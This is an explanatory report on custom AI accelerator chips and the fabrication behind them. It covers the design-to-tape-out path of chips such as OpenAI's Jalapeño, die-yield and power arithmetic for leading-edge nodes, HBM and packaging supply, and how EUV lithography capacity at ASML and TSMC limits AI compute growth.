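# Custom AI chips and advanced semiconductor fabrication: why frontier labs depend on it, and what their chip programmes say about plans to scale

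## What is a custom AI chip, and who makes each part of it?

A custom AI chip is a processor that one company designs, or pays another firm to design, for running its own neural networks. Engineers call it an ASIC, short for application-specific integrated circuit. Custom AI chips are a type of accelerator, a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than an ordinary computer processor can. Most accelerators are merchant chips, which anyone with the money can buy. The best-known examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) of Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's sales alone may reach $428 billion this year, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026).

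Google has designed its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for about a decade. Amazon has the Trainium line and announced its newest member on 1 December 2026, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, showed its first chip in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed on 5 August that it is building a chip design team, according to *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (Liu, 2026).

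None of these companies owns a factory that could make its accelerators. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and for almost all of them the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also makes Nvidia's accelerators, so a lab with its own design still competes with Nvidia for capacity at the same factories, and it buys memory from the same three suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity in the two process families that most accelerators use, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

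### What an accelerator does

A neural network is mostly multiplication. Each layer holds a grid of numbers, the weight matrix $W$, and turns a list of input numbers $x$ into a list of output numbers $y$ by the rule

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words. For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition per weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. An accelerator has thousands of small multiply-and-add units that work at the same time.

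Those units multiply numbers by the model's weights, which in a large model do not fit on the processor and have to be read from separate memory chips. Heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Google's TPU 8i can do up to 10.1 million billion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read about 8,600 gigabytes a second from memory. At 4 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 50 gigabytes. Reading them once takes about 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 milliseconds. A chip that served one user at a time would leave its arithmetic units idle for more than 99% of the time, so operators serve many users in one batch and use each weight for all of them every time it is read.

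Which limit bites depends on the task. When a system reads a prompt it can process many tokens together, and arithmetic is the constraint. When it writes an answer token by token, memory bandwidth is, as OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains. (Inference is the running of a finished model; training is the much longer computation that sets the weights.)

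A merchant chip, such as an Nvidia GPU, has to serve customers with all kinds of workloads, but a company that designs its own chip knows what it will run and can balance arithmetic, memory and networking to suit. Google now makes two chips for this reason, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced them in April 2026. The line between custom and merchant chips is a bit blurry in practice, since Google also rents its TPUs to cloud customers. Custom chips don't usually replace merchant ones either. OpenAI plans to keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely for both training and inference.

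Labs also use the terms "performance per watt" and "scaling" when they explain why they want such chips. Performance per watt is the useful computation a chip delivers for each unit of electrical power, and OpenAI considers it a better standard than performance per chip. Scaling means using more computing power to improve AI. Labs can use the extra computing power for larger training runs (training scaling) or for running the model (inference scaling), for instance by letting it work longer on a problem.

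### From architecture to tape-out

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is easy to trace through the supply chain because the companies involved have said a fair amount about who did what.

The lab first designs the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory it has and how close that memory is to the units, and what kind of links connect it to other chips. OpenAI began this work in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). OpenAI could use information that an outside chip company would not normally see, such as OpenAI's plans for future models and ChatGPT's traffic patterns.

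Before a factory can make a chip, somebody has to turn its architecture into an exact layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, following the rules of one particular manufacturing process. Labs mostly hire a design partner for this. Broadcom did it for Jalapeño, the chip it unveiled with OpenAI, and also supplied networking technology (OpenAI, 2026). Broadcom dominates this business. It was Google's only design partner on the TPU from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon does more of the work itself through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with support from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip supply.

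The design partner commonly arranges production as well. One sign of this is that the partners, not Google or Amazon, hold the finished chips as inventory in their accounts, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the same data notes.

Tape-out is when the chip's designer sends the finished design to the foundry. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, according to Peddie in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*.

OpenAI says its chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes no advanced chip of this kind has been quicker. Peddie puts the time at about 16 months, counting from a blank sheet in mid-2024. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI's nine months start later, at the first RTL, the code that describes what the circuits do. For a lab that is only now hiring its chip team, 16 months is the more relevant number, and Peddie calls even that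 unusually fast for a first chip.

### Wafers, dies and nodes

AI News reported that TSMC makes Jalapeño in Taiwan. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says the chip is made on TSMC's 3 nanometre process. TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across, and builds up the circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

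The finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, each called a die once it is cut out. A lithography machine can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 mm at once, and this reticle limit caps a single die at roughly 858 square millimetres. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Designers who want a bigger processor have to join several dies together, as Nvidia does in its Blackwell generation.

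Some dies will not work, because a speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a circuit. The share that work is called the yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50 to 85% for advanced processes. Larger dies have lower yields because each has more area where a flaw can occur.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as TSMC's N3 ("3 nanometre") or N2. It is safest to treat the name as a model number. A lower number means a newer process with more transistors in the same area, at least within one foundry's range. Decades ago the number roughly matched the length of a part of the transistor, and industry guides still explain it that way. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, defines the node as the size of the transistors. But the numbers kept falling on schedule after the dimensions stopped following them. No important feature of a 3 nanometre chip measures 3 nanometres,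 and its wires and transistors repeat at intervals of tens of nanometres. TSMC's catalogue places the "4 nanometre" process behind Nvidia's B200 in the 5 nanometre family.

The leading edge is the set of most advanced nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 means the 3 and 2 nanometre classes. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But TSMC produces far more than either. It took 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung, according to TrendForce, and analysts commonly estimate that it has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. Anthropic is the one lab that may use a different manufacturer. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, wrote that Samsung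 is the reported manufacturer of the lab's planned chip.

Making a chip is slow even when everything goes well, because a wafer goes through a long sequence of steps and each layer can be built only after the one below it. ECIA gives a manufacturing time of 12 weeks to more than six months, and more complex processes take longer, so leading-edge chips presumably take close to the maximum.

### Memory, packaging and the data centre

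To become an accelerator, a working die needs memory next to it, and ordinary memory modules are far too slow. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the manufacturer stacks memory chips and connects them vertically so that many wires can carry data at once.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Samsung also reportedly supplies HBM4, the current generation, for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference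 Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026).

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only very fine wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, so it usually packages the AI chips it makes.

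Packaging can fail too, and a failure is expensive because it scraps a good die together with its memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages succeed in the mature version of CoWoS, the one that TPUs and Trainium use. For a chip with one die, the number of wafers an order needs is then

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{chips ordered}}{\text{dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

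With 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, each wafer produces about 41 accelerators. A million accelerators would take around 24,500 wafers.

In its methodology, Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and more tests take about another eight. It also estimates that TSMC finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships. These figures are rough, and a separate Epoch AI analysis uses 16 weeks for making the die. Including the time in the wafer factory, even a repeat order for an existing design takes several months to arrive.

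The finished package then goes onto a circuit board, the boards go into racks, and network equipment connects the racks into one system. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, does the board and rack work for OpenAI. Microsoft and other partners will house the machines in their data centres.

OpenAI had engineering samples of Jalapeño running in the laboratory by June 2026, seven months after tape-out. In August it was still qualifying the chip for production and refining the software, and planned to first deploy it at the end of the year. On that schedule, the first working racks would arrive about two and a half years after design began.

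### The main custom chip families

The foundries and nodes below come from Epoch AI for the older TPUs and Trainium2, Tom's Hardware for the TPU 8 pair, and TechInsights for Jalapeño. Those for Microsoft's Maia 200 come from a summary on an aggregator page, FeedBagel's *Google Announces Eighth Generation TPUs with Two Specialized Chip Architectures*.

| Chip | Owner | Foundry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
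| TPU v6 | Google | TSMC | 5 nm |
| TPU v7 | Google | TSMC | 3 nm |
| TPU 8t and 8i | Google | TSMC | 3 nm (2 nm according to heise online) |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | TSMC | 5 nm |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | TSMC | 3 nm |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | TSMC | 3 nm |

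## Why do frontier AI chips need the most advanced fabrication?

TSMC makes every chip in the table above on a 5 nanometre process or a newer one. A wafer from its older production lines costs less than half as much as a 3 nanometre wafer, but labs don't use those lines for their frontier accelerators, mainly because die area and data-centre power are scarce. A newer node gives more computation for the same amount of either.

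An arithmetic unit consists of many transistors, so more units fit on a die if the transistors are smaller. Smaller circuits also use less energy. Each time a transistor switches, it has to charge or discharge the wires and other transistors connected to it, which takes roughly

$$E \approx C V^2$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it holds per volt) and $V$ is the supply voltage. Shorter wires and smaller transistors have less capacitance. A lower voltage would help even more, because it enters as a square, but below a certain voltage transistors become slow and unreliable, and engineers have had little room to lower it since the mid-2000s. Energy has therefore fallen more slowly than area. According to *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on the value of newer nodes, a circuit moved from 12 to 3 nanometres shrinks to 14% of its area but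 still uses 43% of its power.

Designers of frontier chips cannot compensate for bigger transistors with a bigger die, because their dies are already at the reticle limit. Shan and colleagues describe the compute die of OpenAI's Jalapeño as reticle-sized, and Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, has dies of similar size. Joining two dies, as Nvidia does in Blackwell, avoids the limit but takes twice the silicon and power.

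A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, and operators can't quickly get more power when they want to add chips. Grid connections, cooling and backup generators take longer to build than servers do. OpenAI is short of data-centre power more than of money or floor space, Shan and colleagues write, and Nvidia said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that "the data center is power limited today". A site with a fixed power supply $P$ can do

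$$\text{operations per second} = P \times \text{operations per joule}$$

so the only way to get more computation out of it is to use less energy for each operation.

Some people in the industry think that chips are scarcer than power. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption" (quoted by the think tank CNAS, 2026). Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) came to a similar view in March in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. If they are right, labs still have a reason to prefer a newer node, because a lab that is short of wafers wants as much computation as possible from each one. But a queue for 3 nanometre wafers is also a reason to consider processes with a shorter queue.

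### What each node adds

TSMC publishes the gains it expects from each node. The speed and power columns in the table are alternatives. A designer can run the same circuit faster at the same power, at the same speed with less power, or somewhere in between. N3E and N2P are the versions of the 3 and 2 nanometre nodes that TSMC uses for the comparison. A16 and A14 are later processes, and their figures are targets.

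| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic density | Whole-chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | up to +30% | up to −55% | 3x | |
| N5 to N3E | about +20% | more than −30% | about 1.6x | about 1.3x |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.2x | 1.15x |
| N2P to A16 | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | | up to 1.10x |
| N2 to A14 | up to +15% | up to −30% | more than 1.2x | |

The figures come from TSMC, except for the whole-chip density of N3E, which comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*.

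A 30% cut in power lets logic do 1/0.70, or about 1.43, times as many operations with the same energy. The 36% cut at N2P multiplies that by about 1.56. From N5 to N2P, logic can therefore do about 2.2 times as many operations per joule, and about 1.9 times as much logic fits in the same area.

A die full of N3E logic has 1.6 times as many units as an N5 die, and each uses 0.7 times the power at the same speed, so the whole die draws 12% more power (1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12). An N2P die has only 1.2 times as many units as an N3E die, but the whole die draws 23% less power at the same speed. It draws less because it uses a new kind of transistor, the nanosheet, in which the gate that turns the current on and off surrounds the channel on all sides. This gives the gate better control of the current and lets the transistor work at a lower voltage. For a company that has no more electrical power available,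 the step to N2 is arguably better than the step to N3E, although AnandTech fairly found N2's density gain uninspiring when TSMC first announced it.

A real accelerator gains less than the logic columns show, because it also contains on-chip memory and the analogue circuits that drive its external connections. TSMC's whole-chip figures are based on an assumed mix of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuitry.

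### How many dies a wafer yields

The area limit and the cost of defects both follow from simple geometry. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and radius $r$, the number of dies of area $A$ is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\pi r^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of one die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, whose number grows with the wafer's circumference, $\pi d$. For a die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres, this gives 82 − 23, or about 60 dies per wafer, the figure used in the previous section.

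If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per unit of area, the chance that a die has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

If the defect density $D$ is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number for a process that works well, 42% of reticle-sized dies, which cover 8.58 square centimetres each, are flawless. That is about 25 of the 60 on a wafer. A wafer fits about 133 dies of half that size, and 65% of them, or about 86, are flawless. They make 43 pairs, each with as much silicon as one large die. Splitting a large chip in two therefore yields about 70% more chips per wafer, though packaging becomes harder and signals between the halves use energy.

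Designers avoid yields as low as 25 usable chips out of 60 by building in spares. An accelerator consists mostly of identical cores, so if a defect ruins one, the manufacturer can switch it off and sell the chip with the rest. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has built this redundancy into Jalapeño for both cores and memory channels.

Suppose that cores make up 80% of a reticle-sized die and that the design can tolerate defects in two of them. The other 20% of the die has to be perfect, which happens 84% of the time, and the cores have at most two defects 97% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a yield of 81%, or about 49 usable dies per wafer. That yield is near the upper end of Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, and few dies made at yields in that range would be flawless.

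The same formula helps explain why accelerators usually adopt a new node a little late. Defects are more common when a process is young. If $D$ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, only about 11 of the 60 large dies would be flawless, while a phone processor of one square centimetre would still yield 82%. Phone makers can therefore tolerate a young process much more easily. TSMC started volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, but most accelerators that entered production in 2026 use N3.

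### The cost argument of 2020 and what has changed

*AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the best-known case for leading-edge fabrication. It compares chips of equal output made at different nodes, including the electricity each would use.

Khan and Mann started from an imaginary 5 nanometre GPU with an area of 610 square millimetres and 90.7 billion transistors, according to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). They then priced a chip with the same specification at each older node, where it needs more silicon. Their estimates of what the foundry would charge appear in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*:

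| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Chips per wafer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

A 5 nanometre wafer cost more than four times as much as a 16 nanometre wafer but held six times as many of these chips. Based on the last column, the 16 nanometre version would cover about 3,600 square millimetres, four times the reticle limit, so nobody could have made it as a single die.

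The price per chip did not fall between 7 and 5 nanometres, so the advantage of newer nodes had to come from running costs. The 5 nanometre chip cost $426 to produce, including $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing. A 300-watt chip that runs for three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $630 of electricity. In this model, electricity therefore costs more than the chip, and a node that needs several times as much power is uneconomical. Khan and Mann concluded that using older chips raises overall costs at least tenfold.

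This tenfold figure, from *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), is the advantage over a three-year life of "state-of-the-art" chips, defined as 16 nanometres or below, compared with much older technology. It isn't evidence that a chip one or two nodes behind would be ten times worse.

Jones (2020), whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, criticised Khan and Mann's wafer prices in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. He objected that they had used the same profit margin for every node and a depreciation rate that did not match TSMC's accounts. He estimated that their prices were too low for the oldest nodes and too high for 5 nanometres. If he is right, correcting the prices strengthens Khan and Mann's conclusion.

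Changes in chip economics since 2020 have weakened the original argument and created a new one. Frontier accelerators now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-watt chip uses about $2,100 of electricity in three years, a small fraction of what a lab pays for it. (The $426 was a production cost, but a lab that buys merchant chips pays the selling price.) Transistors have also almost stopped getting cheaper. *Defying Moore* puts the cost per transistor at 3 nanometres only 4% below that at 5 nanometres.

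Limited power gives labs a much stronger reason to pay for the newest node, because energy efficiency now determines how many tokens a site can produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same point at the Computex trade fair in 2026 when he equated throughput per watt with revenue.

### When memory is the limit

The most serious objection is that better transistors on the processor die don't increase the bandwidth of the HBM beside it. In the previous section's calculation, a chip writing text for a single user spent nearly all its time waiting for memory. Memory bandwidth also keeps falling further behind arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that in Nvidia's best GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic speed has grown by 69% a year since 2007 and memory bandwidth by only 30%.

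*Defying Moore* puts a number on the objection. It divides a program's running time into a share $r_{bw}$ limited by memory bandwidth, a share $r_c$ limited by arithmetic and a share $r_l$ limited by delays, and speeds up each share by its own factor $s$:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}} + \dfrac{r_c}{s_c} + \dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

For a language model, the shares are about 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because more units fit on the chip and each runs at a higher clock speed. Memory bandwidth stays the same, so $s_{bw}$ is 1, and delays fall by a factor of about 2.6. Overall, the program runs only 2.9 times faster. From 7 to 3 nanometres, the overall speedup is 1.45 times. The formula was reasonably accurate in the article's test on two real Nvidia GPUs. For the language model BERT, it predicted a speedup of 2.3,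 against a measured 2.1.

This is a good argument against expecting a chip's speed to rise in proportion to its transistor density, but it leaves out energy. By the article's figures, a 3 nanometre circuit uses less than half the power of the 12 nanometre version, which helps an operator short of power even when the chip runs no faster. The shares also come from BERT, a small 2018 model that processes text but does not generate it token by token. A chip that mostly generates answers would gain less from a new node than the formula suggests, while one that trains models or processes long prompts could gain more.

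Recent data on how models run in practice support the objection. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Counting arithmetic operations evidently leaves out much of what makes an inference chip useful.

On-chip memory has shrunk much less than logic in recent process generations. Accelerators keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that takes up much of the processor die. At 3 nanometres, SRAM became at most 5% denser while logic gained 60 to 70%, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022*. SRAM scaling improved modestly at N2. Lammers gives a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 32 for the N5 generation, a 19% increase over two nodes in which logic density almost doubled.

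TSMC's standard chip mix is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits. If logic shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and the memory and analogue circuits don't shrink at all, the N3E version of an N5 chip takes up 0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81 of the original area. This makes the chip 1.23 times denser, close to the published figure of about 1.3.

Groq, an American chip company, built its first inference chip on a 14 nanometre process without HBM. The chip kept the weights in about 230 megabytes of SRAM, which is much faster to read than HBM. It served single users very quickly, and people often cite it as proof that inference doesn't need the most advanced fabrication.

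But the older node fits less memory on each chip, so the 50-gigabyte model from the previous section would need about 220 such chips. In a WikiChip Fuse example, SRAM shrank by a factor of 3.6 between TSMC's 16 and 5 nanometre nodes, so about 60 chips of the same size would have been enough at 5 nanometres. Moving to 2 nanometres would only reduce the number to about 50. A company that builds this kind of chip therefore has a strong reason to move to 5 nanometres but not much reason to go further.

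### How much comes from better design

Another objection is that fabrication gets credit for gains that came from design. Nvidia made a version of this case in its 2023 Hot Chips keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, which divided a thousandfold gain in single-chip inference over ten years into its causes. An updated chart hosted by the US National Academies covers 2012 to 2024 and a gain of about 5,000 times. Shorter number formats, which went from 32 bits to 4, contributed the most, a factor of 32. Instructions that do many multiplications at once contributed a factor of 12.5, while skipping zeros and using larger dies contributed a factor of 2 each. The manufacturing process, which went from 28 to 4 nanometres, contributed a factor of only about 3.

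That factor of 3 is probably too low, because the new instructions are physical circuits that designers can only add if they have enough transistors. Logic became about five times denser and 2.5 times faster from 16 to 5 nanometres alone, according to figures in *Defying Moore*. Together, those gains allow at most about 13 times as much arithmetic per unit of area. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips became roughly 200 times more powerful over nearly the same span, from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300. Even if fabrication contributed the full factor of 13, a factor of about 15 is left for design, number formats and extra silicon.

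Nvidia's last two generations, Hopper and Blackwell, are a better test because both use processes from TSMC's 5 nanometre family. Blackwell's improvement over Hopper therefore had to come almost entirely from joining two dies, using shorter number formats, and improving memory and networking.

*Defying Moore* describes a 12 nanometre design, Galileo, that in simulation beats Nvidia chips made on newer nodes. One version ran inference 2.5 times as fast as the 7 nanometre A100, with a die just over half the size. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nanometre H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training. It also used much less energy for the same work.

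Galileo has only been simulated, so its win over a real chip deserves some suspicion. The version meant to match the H100 exceeded the reticle limit. After the design was cut back to 830 square millimetres, its peak speed was 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 756 trillion for the H100, and it was slower at training BERT. Clever design made up for transistors two generations older, but only until the chip reached the limit on its area.

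A lab can benefit from both a specialised design and an advanced node. OpenAI could have put its specialised chip on a cheap older process, but it chose N3P, the same process family that Nvidia uses for Rubin, and so got both gains. Gains from shorter number formats are also nearly exhausted, since there is little left to cut below 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains can continue.

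### Which chips need it most

Moving an accelerator from N3E to N2P would let the same data centre do roughly 1.28 times as much work. This estimate assumes that logic uses 60% of the accelerator's power, and that memory and connections use the rest and gain nothing from the move. The power needed for the same work then falls to 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 = 0.78 of what it was. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved by about 1.34 times a year, almost entirely because of better chips, so a chip one node behind is about a year behind in energy efficiency.

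TSMC took three years to move from N3 to N2. Over three years the usual trend would multiply efficiency by 2.4, so most of the improvement has to come from sources other than the node. A lab can manage with chips one node behind, and until recently most did. In 2025 most accelerators still used the 5 nanometre family, although phones had used 3 nanometre chips for two years. At the end of that year, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, according to IFP, a US think tank.

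The logic of a 3 nanometre accelerator would need about seven times the area and more than twice the power if it were made at 12 nanometres, four or five nodes behind. A developer could spread the logic over several dies, much as Huawei does with older processes in China, but would need far more packaging and more electricity for the same result.

The need for the newest node is greatest in chips that train models, and in inference chips that process long prompts or serve many users at once, because their arithmetic units are busy and use much of the power. The need is weaker in chips that generate answers for a few users at a time, where spending on faster HBM may help more. The newest node adds very little for SRAM and external connections.

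AMD's MI400 accelerator uses N2 only for its compute dies and keeps the surrounding dies on N3, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have all moved their main accelerators to N3, and the same analysts expect AI to take up nearly 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

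## How does lithography limit the amount of AI computing that can be built?

Every N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so TSMC can raise its N3 output only if it has enough of these machines. ASML can make about 65 in 2026, and it expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. Memory makers need the same machines. The supply of EUV machines therefore limits how much AI computing anyone can build in a year, but the limit is fairly high. If chipmakers use every new machine for AI, they could supply roughly 65 to 80 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2028 and 130 to 170 in 2030. By comparison, the US is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

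### How an EUV machine works

To make each layer of a chip, the factory first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then shines light onto a mask, a plate with the layer's pattern at four times its final size, and projects the reduced image onto the wafer. Other equipment washes away part of the resist and etches or fills the gaps, and the factory starts on the next layer.

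No lamp produces enough EUV light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin through a vacuum and hits each one with a series of laser pulses. The first pulses spread the bead out, and the last turns it into a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off the light. The laser fires 50,000 times a second, according to the energy analytics firm Enverus.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. The mirrors consist of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and the best of them reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). The resist needs a certain dose of light, so the machine takes longer to expose each wafer if the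 source is weak.

The machine exposes one reticle-sized field at a time. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions during the exposure, and the wafer then shifts to the next field. Each layer has to line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometres, so the error of each moving part usually has to be below one nanometre.

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

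$$\text{half-pitch} \approx k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor $k$ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25.

The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an $NA$ of 1.35. Even at the theoretical limit, they can't print lines closer than about 71 nanometres apart. Standard EUV machines have a lower $NA$ of 0.33, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter. With a realistic $k$ of 0.32, they can print lines 26 nanometres apart (a half-pitch of 13 nanometres).

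Suppose a layer has wires every 30 nanometres. A factory with DUV machines has to split the pattern over at least three masks, expose and etch the wafer for each one, and keep the patterns aligned. An EUV machine can print the layer in one exposure. Factories can also multiply DUV lines by depositing material along their edges, but this adds steps too, and every extra step takes time and can introduce defects.

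Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview (*Dylan Patel*) that a 3 nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which only about 20 use EUV. The wires get wider towards the top of the chip, where DUV is good enough.

### High-NA machines and TSMC's wait until 2030

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, have an $NA$ of 0.55. This reduces the half-pitch to 8 nanometres, so one exposure can again replace several on the finest layers. The machines cost about $400 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

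High-NA EUV machines shrink the mask pattern by a factor of eight in one direction, instead of four, so a mask of the usual size covers only half the usual field, 26 by 16.5 mm. This matters more for accelerators than for phone chips, because a die that fills the usual field no longer fits, and the factory would have to join two exposures precisely in the middle of it. Masks of twice the length would solve the problem, but they require new equipment throughout the mask industry.

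TSMC announced in September 2026 that it would start using High-NA in production in 2030, with standard-size masks. It plans a pilot line for the longer masks in 2031 and aims to use them in production by 2033. C. C. Wei told shareholders in June that the company already owned High-NA equipment but had kept it out of production because of the cost (CNA, *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高*, 2026).

On TSMC's 15 October earnings call, Wei defended the date, according to 张's report *台積电法说会*, which includes a transcript. He expects High-NA to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030. When an analyst suggested that TSMC was behind its competitors, he denied that adopting High-NA later put it at a disadvantage.

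Intel is the first chipmaker to use High-NA machines in high-volume logic production. It uses them for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, with yields that match those of the standard machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). This is good evidence that High-NA works in a factory, but weaker evidence that it is worth the price, because Intel can make the same layers on either type of machine.

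TSMC's A14 process is due in volume production in 2028, two years before High-NA EUV machines are. TSMC's growth in AI chips up to 2030 therefore depends on standard EUV machines, which the industry now calls low-NA.

### ASML's capacity and order book

In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In September, JPMorgan analysts met ASML's finance chief and reported that the company was studying ways to make more than 110 in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*.

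ASML reported its third-quarter results in October. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that planned supply for both years "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". ASML is now looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase in 2028. Some customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030.

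ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the quarter, up from €9.3 billion the previous quarter, and it expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the full year. It sold 113 new lithography systems, but this total includes DUV machines, so it is a poor measure of EUV output.

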